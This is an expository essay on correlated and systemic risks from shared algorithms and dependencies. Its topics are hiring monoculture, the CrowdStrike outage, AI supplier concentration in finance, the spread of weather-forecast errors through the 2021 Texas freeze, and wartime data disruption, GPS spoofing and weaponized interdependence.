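Suppose two firms want to hire the same strong candidate. Each firm's recruiter independently recognises her 50% of the time, and an algorithm available to both firms recognises her 70% of the time. If both firms recognise her, each is equally likely to hire her. A firm has a better chance of hiring her with the algorithm, whatever the other firm uses, so both adopt it. Each then has a 35% chance, down from 37.5% when both relied on recruiters, because both firms miss her whenever the algorithm does. If the algorithm recognised her more than 75% of the time, both firms would be better off sharing it than using their recruiters.

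The losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated are often small. In one case with three firms, the average value of a hire, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.552 to 0.551. In another, with two firms, the loss was about 4%. The effect disappears under one standard model of ranking errors. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which analyses a different hiring market, also finds no grave risk to overall welfare. Human recruiters may also be less independent than the theory assumes, since people with similar training often have similar prejudices.

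The consequences can be more serious for an individual. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that used the same job description and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, around 20% received none.

Many of those applicants may have been unsuitable. Even if every firm had ranked everyone perfectly, 75% would still have had no interview. The people harmed are suitable applicants whom the models misjudge in the same way, because applying elsewhere doesn't help them. A sound borrower could have the same problem if several lenders used similar credit models.

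### The CrowdStrike outage

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 is a clear recent example of a common-mode failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a component. It involved no AI decision. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent out a faulty update to Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of an attack. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. Airlines cancelled flights, hospitals postponed appointments and some broadcasters went off the air.

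CrowdStrike's own investigation traced the crash to a rule in the update that compared 21 pieces of information, although the program supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted any value for the 21st, so the mismatch had caused no trouble. The new rule required a particular value, so the program tried to read a 21st item beyond the end of its list, which crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike sent the update to all its customers at once instead of trying it on a small group first. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then many machines could not start properly to download a correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

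Recovery also depended on each firm's own systems. Delta Air Lines took days longer than its U.S. rivals to restore its schedule. Delta said a crew-tracking program could not keep up with the number of changes. Southwest had a similar problem in 2022.

AI suppliers could cause a similar failure because they also can change a product for thousands of customers at once. A bank's earlier tests of a model offer little protection if the supplier replaces that model overnight.

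The comparison is weaker in other respects. Falcon runs deep in each computer's operating system, whereas many firms use large AI models over the internet. If a new version of a model fails, the supplier can restore the old one centrally, without technicians visiting every office. A firm that uses the model to draft reports can also wait a day for the fix, but one that uses it to approve payments may have to stop.

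An AI failure might also go unnoticed for longer. Everyone can see that a computer has crashed, but a fraud model that starts missing slightly more fraud after an update keeps producing scores. The CrowdStrike outage is no guide to how long such a failure would last.

### What financial authorities look for

Falcon's market share gave little warning of the damage. The machines that crashed were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many of them supported essential services. The Financial Stability Board (2025), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, proposed indicators in October 2025 that distinguish these aspects of dependence on AI suppliers. In everyday terms, they cover:

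- criticality, or how much harm follows if the service stops
- concentration, or how far firms depend on the same few suppliers
- substitutability, or how easily firms can switch if a supplier fails or a government cuts it off

A supplier with few customers may pose more danger than one with many if the few settle most of a country's payments and have no alternative, while the many could replace their supplier within an hour. The Board found that generative AI depends on a small number of suppliers of specialised hardware, cloud services and pre-trained models. It also said that authorities were at an early stage of monitoring this dependence, with gaps in their data and no standard categories.

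Cecchetti and colleagues argue that the concentration may last because large models cost so much to develop that few new suppliers can enter the market, and because customers face high costs if they leave. They warn that suppliers may not share society's interest in a stable financial system. They explain how harm could arise but don't estimate how likely it is.

By November 2026, the authorities were describing the problem as current. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that advances in AI were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat and deepening connections across the financial system through common technologies and providers. It also judged that the British financial system had been resilient so far.

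Opinions differ on how much this matters for trading. *FIFAI II*, from Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, summarises an October 2025 workshop of more than 50 experts. When asked to choose up to two main contributors to systemic risk from AI, 32% of participants picked dependence on a few outside suppliers and 44% picked autonomous AI that influences markets. Some thought herding was unlikely because Canadian institutions had built their own trading models.

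Firms that build their own models avoid sharing a vendor, but they may still rely on the same data and ideas. The funds in the quant meltdown of August 2007 ran their own models and still ended up with similar portfolios.

The participants generally opposed telling firms which suppliers to use. There are few to choose from, and existing contracts and software make switching difficult. About half favoured new legislation to regulate AI suppliers directly.

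### The case for large suppliers

Spreading firms across many small suppliers could make them less safe. A large supplier can afford security specialists on duty at all hours and several data centres, while a small one may have nobody available to fix a security flaw on a Sunday night.

Suppose each of 20 banks runs its own equipment and is out of service for 20 hours a year, at random times. If they all move to one large provider, they are out of service for the same five hours each year. The total falls from 400 bank-hours a year to 100, but all 20 banks are now down at once, whereas with separate equipment even half of them would almost never be down at the same time. A customer who can wait is better off with the large provider, but someone who always needs at least one working bank may not be.

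The correlation formula gives a similar answer for accuracy. If the 20 default models made independent errors, a single shared model would need an error below 0.22σ to beat their average. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, an error below 0.72σ would be enough. Firms that already train on the same data therefore lose little independence by also sharing a model.

The comparison also depends on whether small suppliers are independent of one another. Many of them may use the same free software or rent space from the same cloud company. But a large supplier is a more attractive target, because one break-in can give an attacker access to many customers. Outage and security records, collected in the same way from large and small suppliers, would help show which effect is stronger.

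Firms can sometimes keep a main supplier and add a backup that fails differently. Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a group of six frontier models, which raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. On one set of examples, the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three strongest models from different companies scored 93.3% by themselves. On a second set, which tested judgements about safety, the mixed group did best.

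A bank could apply the same idea by keeping an older, simpler fraud model on its own servers. On most days that model would catch less fraud than the supplier's. It would help during an outage only if staff had practised switching to it and the servers did not run the same security software.

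## How a failure in one sector reaches the others

A backup model protects a bank against the failure of its own model supplier. It doesn't help if a weather forecast underestimates a cold spell, the electricity grid runs short of power, factories close, and companies that borrowed from the bank can't repay. This can happen even if the bank never used the forecast.

Several groups of people stand between the forecast and the bank. Each acts on what the previous group produced, and each has some way to absorb an error:

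| Stage | Who acts, and on what | How fast | What could stop the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather to electricity demand | Grid operators turn forecasts of temperature and wind into forecasts of demand and wind power | Up to a week ahead, with frequent updates | A second forecast, or a correction before the day arrives |
| Demand to reserves and fuel | Grid operators tell power plants to be ready, and plant owners buy fuel | From days to hours ahead | Spare plants, stored fuel, imported power |
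| Shortage to prices | Traders and electricity suppliers buy and sell power and gas | Seconds to days | Contracts that fixed the price in advance |
| Prices and blackouts to goods | Factories cut production, and carriers delay shipments or charge more | Hours to months | Stocks, backup generators, other suppliers |
| Losses to finance | Lenders demand repayment or more collateral, and insurers pay claims | Days to months | Capital, collateral, reinsurance |

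### From a temperature to a blackout

ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of Texas, forecasts hourly demand for the next seven days using data from two weather companies, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). FERC is the US federal energy regulator, and NERC sets reliability standards for the grid. Like other grid operators, ERCOT then needs enough power plants to meet the forecast demand, plus a reserve in case demand exceeds the forecast or a plant fails.

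As an invented example, suppose a grid expects 60 GW of demand on a cold evening and holds 3 GW of reserve. The evening turns out 3°C colder than forecast, and each degree adds 1.2 GW of demand for heating. The shortage is

error × demand per degree − reserve = 3 × 1.2 − 3 = 0.6 GW.

The same forecast error can do no harm or a lot, depending on the reserve:

| Reserve | Balance | Effect on customers |
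|---|---|---|
| 5 GW | 1.4 GW to spare | None |
| 3.6 GW | Exactly enough | None, unless a plant fails |
| 3 GW | 0.6 GW short | About an hour without power every four days |
| 1 GW | 2.6 GW short | About an hour without power every day |

The last column assumes that the cold lasts and the operator shares the cuts equally by switching off one district after another.

A second forecasting error can use up the same reserve. If the wind farms in the example also produced 2 GW less than expected, the grid with 3 GW of reserve would be 2.6 GW short. Each degree can also add more demand in severe cold, because many homes in the southern United States have extra electric heaters that come on only then. Learned weather models tend to underestimate record-breaking cold, so their errors may be largest when each degree adds the most demand.

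In a storm, a forecast also helps an electricity company decide when and where to send repair crews. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026) notes that most models for predicting power cuts use weather forecasts from physical models, and that researchers have studied AI forecasts much less for their accuracy in predicting damage than for their accuracy in predicting weather. A small error in the predicted wind speed can cause a large error in the predicted damage. If damage rose with the cube of wind speed, a forecast 10% too low would lead the company to expect 27% less damage than it should.

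### Texas, February 2021

Texas had a much better forecast than the grid in the example but a far worse shortage, which AI did not cause. ERCOT's meteorologist began warning colleagues on 28 January that severe cold was possible. ERCOT's forecast of peak demand for 15 February was 8.95% (about 6.9 GW) too low five days ahead, but only 0.05% too low one day ahead. However, an average of 34 GW of generating capacity was unavailable for over two days, and at the worst point ERCOT had to cut off 20 GW of demand.

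Across Texas and the neighbouring states, frozen equipment caused 44% of power-plant failures and fuel problems, mostly gas shortages, caused 31%. In 81% of the failures from freezing, the temperature was above the minimum at which the plant was supposed to work.

The gas and electricity shortages then made each other worse. Many power plants burn gas, while gas wells, processing plants and pipelines need electricity for pumps and compressors. When ERCOT ordered power cuts early on the morning of 15 February, local electricity companies cut off some gas facilities because hardly any gas producers or processors had registered their sites as essential.

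This loop made the crisis worse but didn't start it. FERC and NERC found that 60% of the gas-fired units with fuel problems had failed before ERCOT cut off any customers. FERC's summary attributes 43.3% of the fall in gas production to freezing temperatures and weather, and 21.5% to power losses, though the full report also gives 23.5% for power losses. Both power-loss figures include damage from fallen lines as well as deliberate cuts.

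In the fuel market, a forecast can become accurate too late to be useful. Next-day gas on the standard American market trades only on business days, and Monday 15 February was a public holiday. Plants' best chance to buy gas for the long weekend was therefore on Friday the 12th, when ERCOT's forecast for Monday was still about 3.2 GW too low. By Saturday the error had fallen to about 0.3 GW, but plants had fewer ways to buy gas. A better forecast on Friday might have helped some plants, but it could not have restored supply from frozen wells.

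Connections to other grids were a more effective buffer. The same cold struck the neighbouring grids run by SPP and MISO, but together they could import nearly 13 GW from milder regions to the east, whereas ERCOT can import little more than 1 GW. SPP cut off customers for about four hours in total, and ERCOT for more than 70.

Cuts on this scale are also hard to rotate among customers. ERCOT has to keep at least 25% of demand available for automatic emergency cuts, and hospitals and police stations are exempt from planned ones. The ordered cuts reached 28% of peak demand, so local power companies had too few districts left to rotate, and some people went without power for four days. More than 4.5 million people lost power and at least 210 died. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put the cost to the Texas economy at $80–130 billion.

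FERC and NERC trace both the plant failures and the gas shortage to the cold, which means the safeguards did not fail independently. A second invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a forecast error has to get past four safeguards, and in an ordinary cold spell each one fails a tenth of the time. One cold spell in 100 is a deep freeze, in which each safeguard fails half the time. The chance that all four fail is

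0.99 × (1/10)⁴ + 0.01 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.00072, or about 1 in 1,400.

An auditor who tested the safeguards separately would find that each failed 10.4% of the time. Multiplying those rates gives about a 1 in 8,500 chance that all of them fail together, but the actual risk is six times as high. The rare deep freezes account for 86% of that risk.

### How forecasts move prices

Energy prices start to change long before the cold arrives. Monteux, Arcuri and colleagues compared daily changes in the price of American gas futures from 1990 to 2019 with temperatures in the 12 largest metropolitan areas in *Can extreme weather forecasts lead to a risk premium?*. Prices responded to forecast temperatures, but they responded to actual temperatures only when those differed from the previous day's forecast.

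The effect explains only a small part of the movement in gas prices. A regression that included the weather accounted for 4.7% of the variation in daily returns. Monteux and colleagues also describe a strategy of buying gas for early delivery and selling the following month's contract whenever the two-week forecast was unusually cold. They report that it beat the American share market over 30 years. But the forecasts came from a 2012 weather model that researchers ran on older data, so traders in the 1990s could not have seen them. This casts more doubt on the profits than on the link between forecasts and prices.

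Electricity prices also respond to forecasts of wind and sunshine. *The Impact of Renewable Energy Forecasts on Intraday Electricity Prices* (2019) argues that the effect of a forecast error on prices is not proportional to the size of the error. One reason is that grids normally use their cheapest plants first. An extra gigawatt needed in a windless hour may cost little if efficient plants are idle, but a great deal if only old oil-fired ones are left.

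Energy traders now use learned forecasts widely. Bloomberg's *AI Drives Weather Data Demand Surge for Europe’s Top Forecaster* (2025) reports that over 800 commercial firms bought licences for ECMWF data in 2024, almost 20% more than a year earlier, and that energy companies hold nearly half of the licences. Bloomberg's *DeepMind’s Latest AI Weather Model Targets Energy Traders* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind released WeatherNext 2 with additional tools for energy traders.

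ECMWF's learned weather model is appealing partly because it is fast. It produces a raw forecast in three minutes, while ECMWF's physical model takes 30, according to Energy Connects' *A New AI Weather Model Is Already Changing How Energy Is Traded*. An earlier forecast gives grid operators more time to prepare, but if traders act on it immediately, a faulty forecast could move prices before a meteorologist has looked at it.

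Some traders go further and try to predict the next forecast. Skai's *Οι traders στρέφονται στην ΑΙ για να προβλέψουν τις καιρικές συνθήκες*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg report, describes ForecastEdge, a tool from the weather company Atmospheric G2. It uses machine learning to predict whether ECMWF's two-week outlook will become warmer or colder. A meteorologist at the company said that the market reacts more to these changes than to how accurate the model is. At least ten large trading firms pay for the service.

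Atmospheric G2 claims that ForecastEdge correctly predicts the direction of forecast changes about 70% of the time. An analyst at the Swiss trading firm DXT, which is testing it, wants to know whether it adds any skill. ECMWF's long-range winter forecasts for Europe tend to start too cold and become warmer as the date approaches. If 65% of the changes were to warmer forecasts, a tool that always predicted "warmer" would be right 65% of the time, but it would miss every sudden turn to cold, and those cost traders the most.

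In China, the step from forecast to action has become more automatic. *从“看天吃饭”到“按天交易”，气象预测成新能源的交易基础设施* (陆, 2026) reports that battery operators have begun to build weather forecasts into the systems that decide when to charge, discharge and trade. The energy company Envision says its AI storage system already runs at sites in several provinces and earns high returns. The article also mentions a risk that competing firms' models will become too alike. If those models all wrongly forecast the same calm spell, the batteries would charge ahead of it, raising prices for no reason, and then have little room to store the wind power that arrived.

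There is good evidence that traders use learned forecasts, but public reports give less detail on how far grid operators rely on them to set reserves. A wrong forecast could still affect the grid through gas prices. If it leads traders to expect a mild week, gas becomes cheaper, and owners of stored gas have less reason to keep it for cold weather.

### Factories, ships and the price of goods

Power failures directly affect factories. According to the Dallas Fed analysis cited by FERC and NERC, production in the Texas refining and petrochemical industries fell by half from January to February 2021. Texas has nearly 75% of America's capacity for basic chemicals, and up to 80% of that was offline after the storm. Factories elsewhere turn these chemicals into plastics, paint and packaging, so the analysts expected shortages to last until the end of the year.

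Higher freight rates spread the cost of a failure to people who buy nothing from the affected region. *How Soaring Shipping Costs Raise Prices Around the World* (Carrière-Swallow, Deb and colleagues, 2022), by economists at the International Monetary Fund, uses 30 years of data from 143 countries and finds that inflation rises by about 0.7 percentage points when freight rates double. Importers pay more within two months. The effect on shop prices builds over a year and lasts for up to 18 months.

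A VoxEU column by the researchers gives the same estimate for a sample of 46 economies. The increases are larger in low-income countries, island states and other countries that import much of what they consume. A central bank that people trust to control inflation can limit the effect by keeping wages and other prices from rising in turn.

During the pandemic, the cost of shipping a container rose sevenfold in 18 months. Carrière-Swallow and colleagues expected the 2021 rise to add about 1.5 percentage points to inflation in 2022. Ostry, one of those colleagues, later argued in *The 2021 surge in global shipping costs was a canary* (2023) that leading forecasters and policymakers had paid too little attention to shipping costs.

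A single bad weather forecast would have a far smaller effect. If each doubling of freight rates adds 0.7 percentage points to inflation, a 10% rise adds a little under 0.1. The estimate also concerns worldwide shipping costs, which would barely change if a storm closed one port for a week. A forecast error could noticeably affect inflation only if it contributed to a long disruption on several major routes, and that link is an inference.

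### How losses reach lenders and insurers

Electricity suppliers are often the first companies to run into financial trouble, because they promise customers a fixed price but buy power at a changing one. Suppose a supplier in the invented grid serves a tenth of all customers at $100 per megawatt-hour and has bought in advance only the power the forecast implied. If the grid has 5 GW of reserve, the supplier's customers use 360 MW more than that. At a market price of $150, the supplier loses $18,000 an hour. If the grid has 3 GW of reserve, it can deliver only 300 MW more to those customers, but the shortage might push the price to $2,000. The supplier would then lose $570,000 an hour, or $5.7 million over ten hours.

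If the loss is more than the supplier's capital, its lenders and the plants that sold it power bear the rest. For example, Brazos Electric, a large Texas power cooperative, filed for bankruptcy within weeks of the 2021 freeze because it couldn't pay for electricity it had bought at emergency prices. Gas prices can also ruin a fund. Monteux and colleagues mention Amaranth, which lost $5 billion on gas futures, although the cause was a large bet and not a forecasting model. A fund that has borrowed heavily may also have to sell unrelated assets, which can start the kind of forced selling seen in August 2007.

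Weather-triggered insurance, also called parametric insurance, pays when an agreed measurement crosses an agreed limit. A farmer might receive $10,000 if a nearby weather station records less than 50 mm of rain in June. Payment is quicker than with ordinary insurance because nobody has to inspect the crop first, but the farmer gets nothing if a shower misses the farm and brings the station's total to 50 mm.

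A catastrophe bond works in a similar way on a larger scale. Investors put money into a separate account and earn interest plus a premium from the insurer or government that wants protection. They get their money back when the bond matures unless a qualifying disaster happens first, in which case some or all of it goes to the insurer or government.

Some of these bonds pay according to the insurer's actual losses, and others according to a measurement. In a third type, a specialist firm enters the storm's track and strength into a computer model agreed in advance, and the bond pays according to the damage the model calculates. In the last two types, an error in the measurement or model can lead to a wrong payment with no human judgement in between. Suppose a $100 million bond pays half its value if a hurricane's central pressure falls below 950 hPa. If the official estimate is 949 instead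 of 951, the bond pays $50 million instead of nothing.

The choice of data matters for the same reason. The ERA5 reanalysis underestimates the strongest winds in tropical cyclones, so a contract based on ERA5 wind speeds would pay out too rarely unless its designers allowed for this.

A wrong forecast doesn't normally trigger a payment, because these contracts depend on the weather that occurred. But it can affect a bond's price while a hurricane is approaching. Learned models could do more lasting damage if they generate the simulated storms that insurers use to set premiums. If several insurers used the same model and it made extreme storms too rare, they would all charge too little and hold too little capital.

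Catastrophe bonds also contain a strong buffer, because the investors' money is already in the account. The insurer can collect even if those investors are in trouble elsewhere. With ordinary reinsurance, a disaster might bankrupt the reinsurer, a company that insures other insurers, and leave it unable to pay.

### Has an AI error ever set off the whole chain?

There appears to be no documented case of an AI forecasting error spreading through the power grid to freight and finance. Each piece of evidence covers only part of that path. The Texas case links gas, electricity, factories and at least one bankruptcy, but the demand forecast was accurate by the time the blackouts began. The studies of gas futures and shipping costs estimate averages over decades, mostly before learned weather models were in use.

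Such a case would be hard to identify. Grid operators often combine several forecasts, so investigators would need to know which forecasts an operator had on a given day, how much weight it gave to each, and which decisions it could still change.

The first half of the chain is easier to test. Researchers have run learned weather models on the Texas freeze and reached conflicting conclusions about how they compare with physical models. Researchers could feed those temperature forecasts into an electricity demand model to estimate how many gigawatts short each forecast would have left ERCOT on Friday the 12th, when plants could still buy gas for the weekend.

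## How conflict and state control change the risk

Unlike the Texas freeze, wars, budget cuts and sanctions are choices governments make, and any of them can cause a system that worked well the year before to fail. Fighting changes the conditions that models learned from. A government can stop collecting data that models need, and an army can corrupt that data. A country that controls a service other countries depend on can also threaten to cut them off.

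### War as a change of conditions

American and Israeli strikes on Iran began on 28 February 2026. The Strait of Hormuz normally carries about 20% of the world's oil and gas exports. Within a week of the first strikes, attacks on ships and the loss of insurance cover had almost stopped traffic through it (Hunt, 2026, *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*, CNN).

Eight months later, ship traffic had recovered to only about a third of its 2025 average. The Joint Maritime Information Center's *Update 113 to JMIC Advisory Note* (2026) gives that average as about 138 ships a day. In the four days to 11 November 2026, about 34 ships a day passed with American help, and trackers counted between a handful and about a dozen others.

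A stock-ordering system can fail in these conditions even if its demand forecast is perfect, because delivery times have changed. If weekly demand averages *m* with a typical variation of σ, and delivery takes *L* weeks with a typical variation of τ, the uncertainty about how much a firm will need before its delivery arrives is

s = √(L × σ² + m² × τ²).

The first term comes from variation in demand and the second from ships arriving early or late. Suppose a factory uses about 100 drums of a chemical a week, give or take 20, and delivery takes four weeks, give or take half a week. Then *s* is 64, and covering nine deliveries out of ten requires a target of 400 + 1.28 × 64, or about 482 drums. If war lengthens delivery to six weeks, give or take two, *s* rises to 206 and the old target covers only about 28% of deliveries.

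Correcting the system raises the target to about 864 drums, so the factory orders an extra 382 at once, nearly four weeks' supply. If its competitors update their systems in the same month, suppliers and the remaining shipping routes face a surge in demand when they have the least capacity to meet it.

Conditions also changed more than once. City AM's *Bank of England* reported that in April the Bank called the global environment "materially more unpredictable" and expected large shocks that might overlap. According to the Bank of England, an American-Iranian memorandum had brought energy prices back to just above their pre-war level by July. Fighting then escalated again, and NDTV Profit's *AI Debt, Iran Conflict Can Deepen Financial Market Risks, BoE Warns* reported in September that bond yields had reached levels not seen since 2008. A price model retrained on spring data would have been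 fitted to wartime conditions just before the lull, and retraining it on data from the lull would have made it wrong by autumn.

In financial markets, the conflict set off the kind of forced selling that hurt funds in August 2007. The Bank of England found that hedge funds reducing their borrowing had amplified movements in British government bonds during the worst of the early volatility. In November, the Bank reported that similar selling had helped push up French government bond yields, though the effect on other markets was limited. It also noted that many of these funds follow similar strategies in several countries. The Bank does not attribute the selling to learned models, and a fund with a fixed borrowing limit would have had to sell anyway.

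Nobody appears to have published measurements of how forecasting, routing or trading models performed during the conflict. Companies could measure this fairly easily. A shipping line could take the arrival times its model predicted on 27 February for the following month and compare the model's errors with those from an ordinary month. It could then run the same comparison for a simple rule, such as assuming each voyage will take as long as the last one. If the simple rule did better than the model in March, the model's extra detail had become a disadvantage.

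### The dispute over American weather data

Countries have withheld weather data in wartime before. The Allies kept their reports secret during the Second World War, and in 1943 a German submarine crew set up an automatic weather station in Labrador to get some of the missing information. Members of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a United Nations agency, have now agreed to exchange their core observations freely. A forecast for Europe next week depends partly on measurements made over North America today.

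Staff shortages caused the recent reduction in American weather observations. The National Weather Service lost about 15% of its staff in 2025. In March 2025, *Reduction of Radiosonde Observations (RAOB) to One Flight Per Day* (Hopkins, 2025) announced that six of the service's sites would launch one weather balloon a day instead of two. Each balloon carries an instrument package called a radiosonde up through the atmosphere. In April, *Temporary Reduction of Radiosonde Observations* (Hopkins, 2025) warned of further cuts and said the service was looking for other sources of data. CBS News' *National Weather Service ordered to resume twice-daily weather balloon launches* counts at least 13 affected sites out of nearly 100.

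By 2026, large areas from the Great Plains westwards often had no morning weather balloon launch at the time the WMO standard requires. National Weather Service offices returned to the normal schedule on 1 November, several weeks after the service ordered it, according to Gerard (2026), in *NWS resumes normal morning balloon releases at CONUS upper air sites*. Gerard, a retired government meteorologist, adds that gaps in Alaska seem to be continuing and that these can affect forecasts for the rest of North America.

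Critics link several poor forecasts to the missing balloons. Amo (2026), in a letter with other members of Congress, pointed to tornadoes near Kansas City on 13 April 2026. No balloon had gone up west of the area beforehand, and the tornado watch came only 30 minutes before the first tornado touched down. In October 2025, a storm in Alaska drove over 1,000 people from their homes. Before it arrived, most of the balloon launches planned for the area had not taken place. The New Republic's *Weather Service Scrambles in Hurricane Season After Trump Purge* quotes Rick Thoman, a climate specialist in Alaska, who found it "inconceivable" that the missed launches had not affected the forecast.

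NOAA, the Weather Service's parent agency, denies that its launch schedule caused it to miss any tornadoes. The Korea Times' *Your weather app could soon develop blind spots* (2026), a column critical of the cuts, concedes that nobody has measured a decline in forecast quality. A Weather Service spokesperson told The Guardian that satellites, balloons, buoys and ground stations still supplied "a wealth of weather data". The spokesperson also said that NOAA's new AI models supplement its physical models rather than replace them.

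In *Will Fewer Balloon Weather Observations Mean Reduced Forecast Skill?* (June 2025), the meteorologist Cliff Mass found no decline in forecast skill, although he estimated that balloon launches had fallen by about 10%. American five-day rain forecasts scored better in March 2025 than in March 2024, and he noted that about 99% of the data in weather models comes from satellites. But he also pointed out that 2025 may have been an easier year to forecast, and he was writing before the widespread morning gaps of 2026.

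Average scores are a weak test in any case. Suppose the missing balloons increase the error in one forecast in 50 by a quarter. The average error would rise by only 0.5%, which would be hard to detect amid normal variation between years, but the affected forecast might be the one before a tornado. Mass recommends running the same forecasts with and without the balloon data, which would separate the effect of the cuts from chance variation in the season's weather.

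Researchers have also tested learned weather systems with some observations missing. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) evaluated ObsCast, which forecasts directly from observations. Withholding a random 30% of its surface stations barely changed its errors, and withholding 50% increased them only modestly over the next 18 hours. *HealDA* (2026) describes a learned data assimilation system whose errors rose by about 5–10% for most quantities when data from some satellite instruments was missing. A conventional system would probably have been less affected by a short gap, because its previous forecast carries information forward from older observations.

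Neither test closely matches what happened in the United States. When stations drop out at random, data from nearby stations can make up for the loss, but the American gaps were next to one another and in the direction much of the country's weather comes from. The ObsCast test also removed only surface stations, whereas balloons measure the air above them.

It can be hard to tell whether war or budget cuts caused a disruption. Arizona Daily Star's *Global helium crisis sucks air out of Tucson weather balloon flights* reports that the Tucson office stopped launching weather balloons because of a helium shortage worsened by the conflict. About a third of the world's helium production has been offline since March, but Tucson's last recorded launch was on 25 January, more than a month before the strikes. NOAA says the real problem was that a supplier could not safely deliver helium to the roof.

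### False positions at sea

Armies can do more direct harm to data. A ship's GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of faint radio signals from several satellites. Jamming drowns out those signals with noise, so the receiver can't calculate its position. Spoofing replaces them with imitations, so the receiver reports the wrong position. Spoofing is often more dangerous because the crew may not notice it.

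The error then spreads to other ships, because large vessels broadcast their position through the Automatic Identification System, which exists mainly to prevent collisions. The Radionavigation Laboratory's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) explains that a ship broadcasting a false position appears in the wrong place on every nearby ship's display. Merchant ships are usually not the target. The laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* suggests that both sides in the Iran war were probably interfering with satellite navigation signals, partly to divert drones.

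Most of the public counts come from Windward, a company that sells ship-tracking software. Its *GPS Jamming Is Now a Mainstream Maritime Threat* (2026) covers 2025 and early 2026, and its *Middle East on the Precipice* covers the brief war of June 2025. Lloyd's List Intelligence, a competitor, gave its own figures to Hunt.

| Period | Area | Ships affected | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–18 June 2025 | Gulf and Hormuz | 972 a day on average | Windward |
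| July–September 2025 | World | 11,600 | Windward |
| October–December 2025 | World | 6,700 | Windward |
| First 24 hours of the 2026 war | Gulf | Nearly 1,100 | Windward |
| 28 February – 3 March 2026 | Gulf | 655 | Lloyd's List Intelligence |
| 7 March 2026 | Gulf | Over 1,650 | Windward |

The two companies must be using different definitions, since Windward found more ships in one day than Lloyd's List did in four. The gap is wider for "events". Windward counted about 978,000 in the first quarter of 2026, 98% of them in the Gulf. Lloyd's List logged 672 on 2 March, and even at that rate a full quarter would total only about 60,000. Ship counts are therefore a better guide than event counts, and comparisons are safest within one company's figures.

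Some sources also misdate figures. The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026) quotes an expert who told a British parliamentary hearing that jamming had affected 970 ships a day in June 2026. That number nearly matches Windward's figure for June 2025.

Interference has already disrupted shipping, and it led Qatar to halt navigation for two days in October 2025. On 17 June 2025, the tanker Front Eagle collided with another tanker off the United Arab Emirates, hours after severe jamming. Its owner blamed an unspecified navigational error, so the link with jamming is plausible but unproven. The much larger fall in Hormuz traffic in 2026 is poor evidence of what jamming alone can do, because ships also faced missiles and drones.

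Automated systems that use ship positions get the same false data. A port's arrival forecasts may be wrong for every ship in the area at once, which is a common-mode failure even if each port has its own model. Banks and insurers also use positions to check whether a ship has visited a port under sanctions. Windward reports that false positions at Iranian ports have set off false alerts in these checks.

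Suppose a bank screens 1,000 ships. Five have called at an Iranian port, and spoofing falsely places another 100 there. Even a screening program that made no errors of its own would raise 105 alerts, of which only about 5% would be correct. The bank could ignore positions from the affected area, but it would then miss the five real visits. Satellite radar offers an independent check on ships' positions. Windward sells such checks, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but comparing two unrelated sources is good practice.

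### Dependence as leverage

Cutting off a service on purpose requires control over it. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, explain why a few governments have that control. Global networks for money and information tend to develop hubs, which have far more connections than other points. Everyone benefits from using a hub because everyone else uses it, but their reliance on it gives power to the government with authority over the hub.

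That government can use the hub in two ways. It can watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard can see every cell. It can also deny an opponent access, which they call the chokepoint effect. Either use requires both legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that allow the government to use it.

Their two main cases show why both conditions matter. Banks around the world send payment instructions through SWIFT, a messaging network based in Belgium. The United States and its allies together could get data from SWIFT and exclude Iranian banks from it. On the internet, the United States could get data from American companies without its allies' help, but it lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other countries be cut off.

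*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as the ability to use a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. Its effects are hard to count because a government can give way to a threat without there being any outage to record.

Cloud computing fits the theory well. American companies run most of the world's largest cloud services, and a 2018 American law lets investigators demand data that those companies store abroad. In at least one documented case, European sanctions led an American supplier to cut off an Indian company. Microsoft suspended email and messaging for Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, in July 2025 after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. Microsoft restored the service about a week later, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. A cut-off affecting a whole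 country's banks or ports is still only a fear.

Denying access to AI chips is documented government policy. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China. The rules also cover many chips that factories elsewhere make with American technology. Nvidia then designed slower versions for Chinese customers, and in 2023 the United States restricted those too.

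Export controls on chips cause disruption more slowly than a cloud cut-off, because chips already in a data centre keep working. A lender that lost its cloud account could be unable to score a loan application that afternoon. A Chinese retailer that couldn't buy new chips could continue to forecast demand on its existing machines, and a model for a single task like this usually needs far less computing power than a large language model.

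China's Ministry of Transport runs LOGINK, a free platform on which ports, carriers and freight companies share data about ships and cargo. It is more a feared source of disruption than a documented one. In 2022 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, warned that the Chinese government could use LOGINK to see what foreign companies and armed forces were shipping. More than 20 ports outside China had agreed to cooperate with the platform. Congress later restricted its use by American ports that receive federal grants.

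There appears to be no public case of China using LOGINK to delay or divert foreign cargo. Ports also depend on LOGINK less than banks depend on SWIFT, because they can still exchange data with carriers directly or through other systems. But LOGINK could still be used for surveillance, since even some of the world's cargo records could reveal a great deal about the companies that use the platform. Outsiders would find such surveillance hard to detect.

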